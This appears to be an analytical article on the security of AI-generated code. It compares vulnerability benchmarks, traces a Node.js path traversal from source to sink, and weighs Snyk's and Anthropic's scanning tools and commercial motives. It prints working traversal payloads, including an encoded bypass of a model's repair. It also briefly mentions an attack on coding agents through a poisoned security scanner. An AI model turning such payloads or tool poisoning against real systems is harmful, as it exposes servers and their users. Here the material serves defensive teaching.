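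Veracode's average pass rate of 56% combines very uneven results for different flaws. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives pass rates of about 83% for SQL injection and 87% for weak cryptography, but only 15% for XSS and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a program's log. The average therefore depends heavily on which flaws Veracode includes. It would have been about 85% if Veracode had tested only SQL injection and cryptography, and about 14% if it had tested only XSS and log injection.

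Tenzai, another company that sells security products, had five coding agents build three applications each. It found 69 vulnerabilities, or 4.6 per application, but no exploitable SQL injection or XSS. Flaws in authorization, the rules about which user may do what, kept recurring. On XSS the two companies seem to contradict each other completely, yet both results could be right:

| Test | Task | Flaws covered | Result |
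|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Complete short programs in risky situations | Common known weaknesses | About 40% vulnerable |
| Veracode | Complete a block of code | Four kinds, without authorization | 56% pass on average |
| Tenzai | Build a whole application | Many kinds, including authorization | 69 flaws in 15 applications |
| Wu and colleagues | Rewrite code that once had a flaw | 24 kinds | Best agent: 25.1% working and secure |

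An agent that builds a whole application can choose a framework such as React, which escapes text by default. A model completing a few lines may have to add the escaping itself. So the same model could fail Veracode's XSS tasks but build an application without XSS. Veracode tested for four kinds of flaw, which did not include authorization, so its test could not have found the most persistent problem Tenzai found.

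The measured rate of insecure code also depends on how the code is judged. A scanner can flag code that no attacker could exploit, as probably happened with Tal's upload endpoint. Yu and colleagues compared two other scanners with real attacks on working code generated by models, and the results disagreed in 36.8% of cases. The scanners missed 40% of the code that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of the code that withstood them.

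Tenzai also tested only 15 applications. If 18% of agent-built applications had exploitable XSS, a sample that size would have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.82¹⁵), assuming the applications were independent. They weren't fully independent, because the agents all built the same three applications. Tenzai's result is good evidence that these flaws aren't everywhere, but it doesn't show that agents have stopped producing them.

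Both companies benefit when customers worry about AI-generated code, which is a reason to look closely at what they chose to test. However, Tenzai also reported that two well-known flaws were absent, a finding unlikely to help its sales.

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, from October 2026, comes from university researchers and Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six tested. It has 450 tasks, and it attacks the finished code instead of only scanning it. The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. That is a poor result, but the tasks were hard, and it can't serve as a general failure rate because Wu and colleagues built every task from code that had been vulnerable and favoured complicated fixes. The benchmark also doesn't show that agents are worse than people, since the original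 vulnerable code would have scored zero.

Its results by type of flaw agree with Tenzai's on where agents struggle. Agents avoided memory errors most often, in 34.3% of attempts, compared with 18.3% for access control flaws and 0.7% for information exposure. A bounds check is part of the code the agent is writing, but to know which data a user may see, the agent has to work out a policy that nobody has stated. For three of four agents, adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the success rate by 15 to 22 points, but most of their results were still broken or insecure. The added sentence hardly helped with information exposure.

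Sun and colleagues' C and C++ experiment included the newest models in these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. Both wrote vulnerable code more often when similar code in the project was vulnerable. The experiment used twenty pairs of tasks chosen around known memory errors, so it can't provide an overall rate of vulnerable code for either model. It does show that newer models still copy insecure patterns from the open project, as Copilot did in 2024.

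## Review, scanning and Snyk's commercial interest

Developers can't control which patterns an assistant has learned, so Tal's advice covers what to do with its suggestions. Across several posts, he recommends that developers treat a suggestion as untrusted, read it, replace dangerous functions with safe ones, scan the file when they save it, and keep learning about the flaws that turn up.

Using safe functions is the easiest part of this. In the September 2024 post, Tal shows a chat page that inserts a model's answer with `innerHTML`, which makes the browser parse the answer as HTML. The fix is to use `innerText`, which inserts the answer as plain text, so nobody has to work out whether an attacker could get a script into it.

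Reading the code is harder. For *Can a Node.js Secure Code Review Find Future Vulnerabilities?*, Tal posted some file-upload code on social media and asked his friends for comments. They raised very large files, a race between checking for a file and writing it, missing checks on the file's type, and the permissions on the server's folder. Nobody mentioned path traversal, which Tal says they "totally missed". He admits that the code has no path traversal, because it hashes the user's file name before building the path, but he means that a later change might drop the hashing. The exercise makes human review look rather good, because the reviewers can hardly be blamed for missing a flaw that nobody has written yet, and they raised a question about permissions that analysis of the code alone couldn't settle.

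Snyk Code then scans each file when the developer saves it. It underlines any suspect line in the editor and shows how data reaches that line. It also gives a priority score and a short lesson on that kind of flaw.

### Following a file name from source to sink

Tal's GPT-4o post contains a good example of what a scanner does. He built a small banking application in Node.js with a deliberate flaw. The route handler, the function that answers a customer's request, takes a file name from `req.body.report_name` and passes it to code that, in condensed form, does this:

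```
const name = path.normalize(decodeURIComponent(filename));
return readFile(path.join(process.cwd(), ASSETS_DIRECTORY, name));
```

`decodeURIComponent` turns codes such as `%2e` and `%2f` back into `.` and `/`. `path.normalize` then tidies the path, and `path.join` adds it to the folder of bank statements. Suppose that folder is `/app/assets/statements` and an attacker asks for `../../../etc/passwd`:

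| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Source: `req.body.report_name` | `../../../etc/passwd` |
| After decoding | `../../../etc/passwd` |
| After normalising | `../../../etc/passwd` |
| After joining | `/etc/passwd` |
| Sink: `readFile` | The server's list of user accounts |

A SAST tool finds the flaw without sending this request. It marks everything in the request body as untrusted and follows the mark through each assignment and function call. The mark stays after decoding, normalising and joining because the resulting value still depends on the attacker's text. Only a safeguard that the tool recognises would remove the mark, and this code has none, so the marked value reaches `readFile` and the tool reports path traversal.

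Now suppose a customer asks for `statement-1042.pdf`, which belongs to somebody else. The path stays inside the folder, but nobody wrote a check that the statement belongs to the logged-in customer. A scanner has no information about who owns which statement, or whether the bank means the file to be public. Manoj Nair, Snyk's chief innovation officer, acknowledged this limit in an interview with Witts (2026), published as *Snyk*. He said that Snyk's dynamic testing, which sends requests to a running application, finds broken authorization that neither static analysis nor a model reading the code can find. A tester needs only two test accounts to try this on the bank, logging in as one customer and requesting the other's statement.

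### GPT-4o's two repairs

Snyk Code flagged the bank's path traversal, and Tal used the warning in a prompt asking Copilot, running GPT-4o, to fix it. The first suggestion rejected some names:

```
if (filename.startsWith('/') || filename.startsWith('..')) {
```

Tal gets past this check with `./../../../etc/passwd`, which starts with a single dot. The suggested code sends an error to the customer, so it evidently belongs in the route handler, before the normalising step. That step then removes the leading `./` and leaves `../../../etc/passwd`, which the check was meant to stop. The test for `..` would have worked after normalising. The test for `/` was unnecessary, since `path.join` would put `/etc/passwd` under the statements folder anyway.

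The second suggestion also changed the route handler:

```
const filename = path.basename(req.body.report_name);
```

`path.basename` keeps only the last part of a path, so `../../../etc/passwd` becomes `passwd`. Tal's answer is to encode the dots and slashes:

```
%2e%2e%2f%2e%2e%2f%2e%2e%2fetc%2fpasswd
```

The string here contains no slash, so `path.basename` returns all of it. Later code decodes it to `../../../etc/passwd`. Tal explains how this attack would work but doesn't show it being run, and the handler he prints calls a function with a slightly different name from the one that reads the file. The attack works if the two listings belong together.

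A sound repair decodes first, then works out the full path and checks that:

```
const root = path.resolve(process.cwd(), ASSETS_DIRECTORY);
const full = path.resolve(root, decodeURIComponent(filename));
if (!full.startsWith(root + path.sep)) {
    throw new Error('Illegal path');
}
return readFile(full);
```

Both of Tal's attacks now produce the path `/etc/passwd`, which the check rejects. Nothing changes `full` between the check and when the file is read. But the repair still lets a customer read somebody else's `statement-1042.pdf`. It would be better for the server to accept a statement number and look up both the file and its owner.

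Tal blames the failures on missing context, since the model couldn't see the whole path from source to sink. The second repair fits that explanation, because it would have been adequate if no later step had decoded the name. By the same reasoning, a model that reviews its own code with the same partial view may well repeat the mistake. Nair similarly objects to self-review, comparing it to "marking your own homework".

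Two suggestions from one model are very little evidence about models in general. Tal doesn't say how much of the application Copilot could see, and a coding agent today can open the other file itself. But he wrote that relying on language models to find or fix flaws was not sufficient "at this point in time", and that models tuned for security might change this.

### Models that find vulnerabilities

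On February 20, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches for people to approve. CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains in *AI-Driven Code Analysis* that the tool checks each finding in several stages to remove false alarms. Developers using the tool with Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software that experts had missed, some for decades.

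Anthropic's later model Mythos went further. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, a Snyk competitor, asked other models to find a vulnerability that Mythos had discovered, and none did. They came closer when shown only the function containing the flaw, but none found it reliably. A general verdict on models based on GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to the best ones.

Snyk replied to Anthropic's release within three days. In a table in *Claude Code Security* (2026), it rated Claude's ability to discover vulnerabilities as "Excellent" and its own as "Complementary". Snyk argued, however, that a model's findings need deterministic validation, meaning a check that gives the same result whenever it runs on the same code. Such a check lets a developer tell whether a repair has removed a warning, but a deterministic scanner with no rule for a flaw will miss it every time. Snyk Code missed 19 of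 the 108 vulnerabilities in Tal's own October comparison. Nair told Witts that security "has to be right deterministically, 100% of the time", but Snyk's scanner doesn't meet that standard either.

There is good evidence that models' findings vary between runs. In *VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal and colleagues compared 250 scans by Claude models with a list of Snyk Code's findings. Claude reported 161 distinct flaws that were not on the list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 in all five. Findings that were on the list were much more consistent, with 134 of 158 appearing every time, according to ThreatCluster's *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0 Reveals Inconsistencies in LLM Security Findings*. The best configuration of Claude found 81% of the list. This measures agreement with Snyk Code, not accuracy, and some of the 161 extra reports may have been real flaws that Snyk missed.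 A repeated finding can also be wrong, as when Claude reported the same false SQL injection in all 25 runs on one application.

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, supports the point about variation without using Snyk's list. The researchers gave 50 models ten attempts each at 50 publicly known vulnerabilities. In a single pass, the strongest model would find an expected 26.7 of them. This is not a normal success rate, because the researchers chose vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others, but it does show that a single report of "no findings" may mean little. Repeating the scan helps, but less than it would if all flaws were equally easy to find. If every run had an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, five runs would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the 50% is instead an average over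 easy and hard flaws, five runs will miss more than that, because they are likely to keep missing the hard ones.

On May 7, 2026, Snyk (2026) announced that it had built Claude into its platform to find and rank vulnerabilities and write fixes. Its automatic fixer now combines Claude Opus 4.7 with Snyk's collection of more than 35,000 expert repairs. According to a Snyk post republished by ThreatCluster, Opus fixed 64% of the Python samples on its own and 88% with Snyk's data. Snyk ran that test itself, but even 64% is far better than GPT-4o's two failures out of two.

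Tal's statement that a language model is "not a security tool" is therefore out of date. Both Anthropic and Snyk sell security tools that include language models, and these models find real flaws. His doubt about relying on a model alone has held up better. Anthropic has a strong incentive to show that Claude can check its own work, yet it doesn't rely on Claude alone. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Several review agents with separate, narrow tasks examine each change, but Anthropic also runs SAST tools, and people review the most critical code.

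Tal's position has also changed. In the introduction to the June 2026 post on VulnBench, as copied on ThreatCluster, he concedes that models "sometimes spot issues that a static analyzer misses". He objects that they don't do so consistently, a narrower and much better supported claim than the one he made about GPT-4o. At a London conference the same year, he spoke about agents' skills instead and argued that companies should treat them as part of the software supply chain, according to Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*.

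### Scanners that agents call

Scanning on save suits a developer who accepts one suggestion at a time. An agent may change dozens of files that nobody opens, so Snyk now lets agents run the scans themselves. In August 2025, it launched Secure at Inception, a set of features that includes an MCP server through which agents can use its scanners (Snyk, 2025). The agent writes code, calls a tool such as `snyk_code_scan`, reads the findings, changes the code and scans again. The tool needs a Snyk account, and the free plan limits monthly tests, as Real Python notes.

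Tal helped to promote this on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products. *Snyk Studio*, a page posted there by fmerian, lists him as a "Maker" of the product, which packages the MCP server with instructions telling the agent when to scan. Tal wrote on the page that security has to come in when the agent suggests code, "not after the commit", and not even when the developer first saves the file. This revises his 2024 advice. One commenter asked who would check Snyk Studio, given its false positives and negatives, and said that a person should still look at code handling passwords or encryption. Tal invited him to try the product and offered to go through any false positives on a call, but didn't respond to the point about human review.

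Tal also published an agent skill, which Tessl's *snyk-security* reproduces. An agent following it is meant to scan, analyse, fix and verify code, and to repeat this until Snyk reports no critical or high-severity findings. This is sensible for flaws the scanner can detect, but an agent could finish the routine without adding the bank's missing ownership check, and nobody is required to read the result. The agent is also meant to use Snyk when somebody just asks whether their code is secure, "even if Snyk is not mentioned by name". This is convenient for developers who have chosen Snyk, and it also benefits Snyk commercially.

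A scanner inside the agent's workflow is also one more thing to trust. SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Snyk itself has identified a working attack that used a poisoned security scanner. Evo Agentic Development Security, which Snyk released in June 2026, controls which tools an agent may use and what it does while running, as well as the code it writes.

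### What Snyk gains from the advice

Snyk Code, the scanner Tal recommends, brought in $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, according to Snyk (2024). That was about a third of the company's total. An outside estimate, Sacra's *Snyk at $326M ARR growing 7% YoY* (2026), puts the share at roughly 40% for February 2026. Tal's September 2024 post ends by telling readers to install the extension. Posts on his own blog instead advertise his books, including one on path traversal.

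Models that review code threaten this income. CSIS names Snyk among the companies whose core business Claude Code Security could severely damage. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* adds that AI companies can compete with the scanners without outperforming them, if their tools are good enough and come with a subscription the customer already pays for. In June 2026 Snyk laid off about 90 people, and Globes' *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* reported that Anthropic's launch had hurt Snyk's reputation.

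Snyk's commercial interest has changed with its products. In 2024 it stood to gain if customers believed that models couldn't do security work. Now that it sells Claude's reasoning together with its own scanner, it gains if customers believe they need both. Tal and his colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that both are needed. Their figures support this, but researchers outside Snyk should repeat the comparison.

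Snyk's commercial interest is clearer in the case of the upload endpoint. Snyk's page on its MCP server advertises the scanner with a picture of it finding path traversal in a Node.js upload server written by ChatGPT. The picture shows either Tal's demonstration or one very like it. If it is Tal's, Snyk is advertising its scanner with what was probably a false alarm.

Snyk's figures on AI-generated code need similar care, because they often measure something other than code. Snyk's *Newsroom Archiv* lists a release about a "perception gap" in companies' readiness for AI. A survey of perceptions can show what people believe about their tools, but not how often the code is vulnerable. Snyk's 2026 report on agent adoption draws on more than 500 customers' systems, and the figures Snyk quotes from it count models and other components. In its May announcement, Snyk follows those counts by saying,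 without a separate source, that nearly half of AI-generated production code contains vulnerabilities.

Other writers have added to the confusion by crediting a figure of 48% to different sources. Kim's *Snyk + Claude* credits it to a Snyk developer report, while Calcalist's *Cyber unicorn Snyk targets AI era with major platform launch* credits it to a Georgetown University study. That study is probably the 2024 report by Ji and colleagues, which tested code generated by language models. If so, the figure is based on code, but not on code from Snyk's customers or current models.

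Nair told Witts that vulnerabilities per developer in customers' code had risen between two and ten times in a year, and that he could attribute this only to AI. But developers who use agents also write far more code. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, vulnerabilities per developer would rise eightfold even if each line were as safe as before. Vulnerabilities per thousand lines would be a fairer measure.

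None of this makes Tal's advice wrong. He prints the code in his posts, so readers can check his reasoning without trusting Snyk and tell the weak examples from the strong ones. People who don't sell scanners also recommend caution. Pearce and colleagues, the academics who tested Copilot in 2021, advised developers to stay vigilant and to pair it with security tools. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let agents act with the developers' full permissions and minimal human oversight. Much of what Tal recommends, such as reading a suggestion before running it or changing `innerHTML` to `innerText`, is free and earns Snyk nothing.
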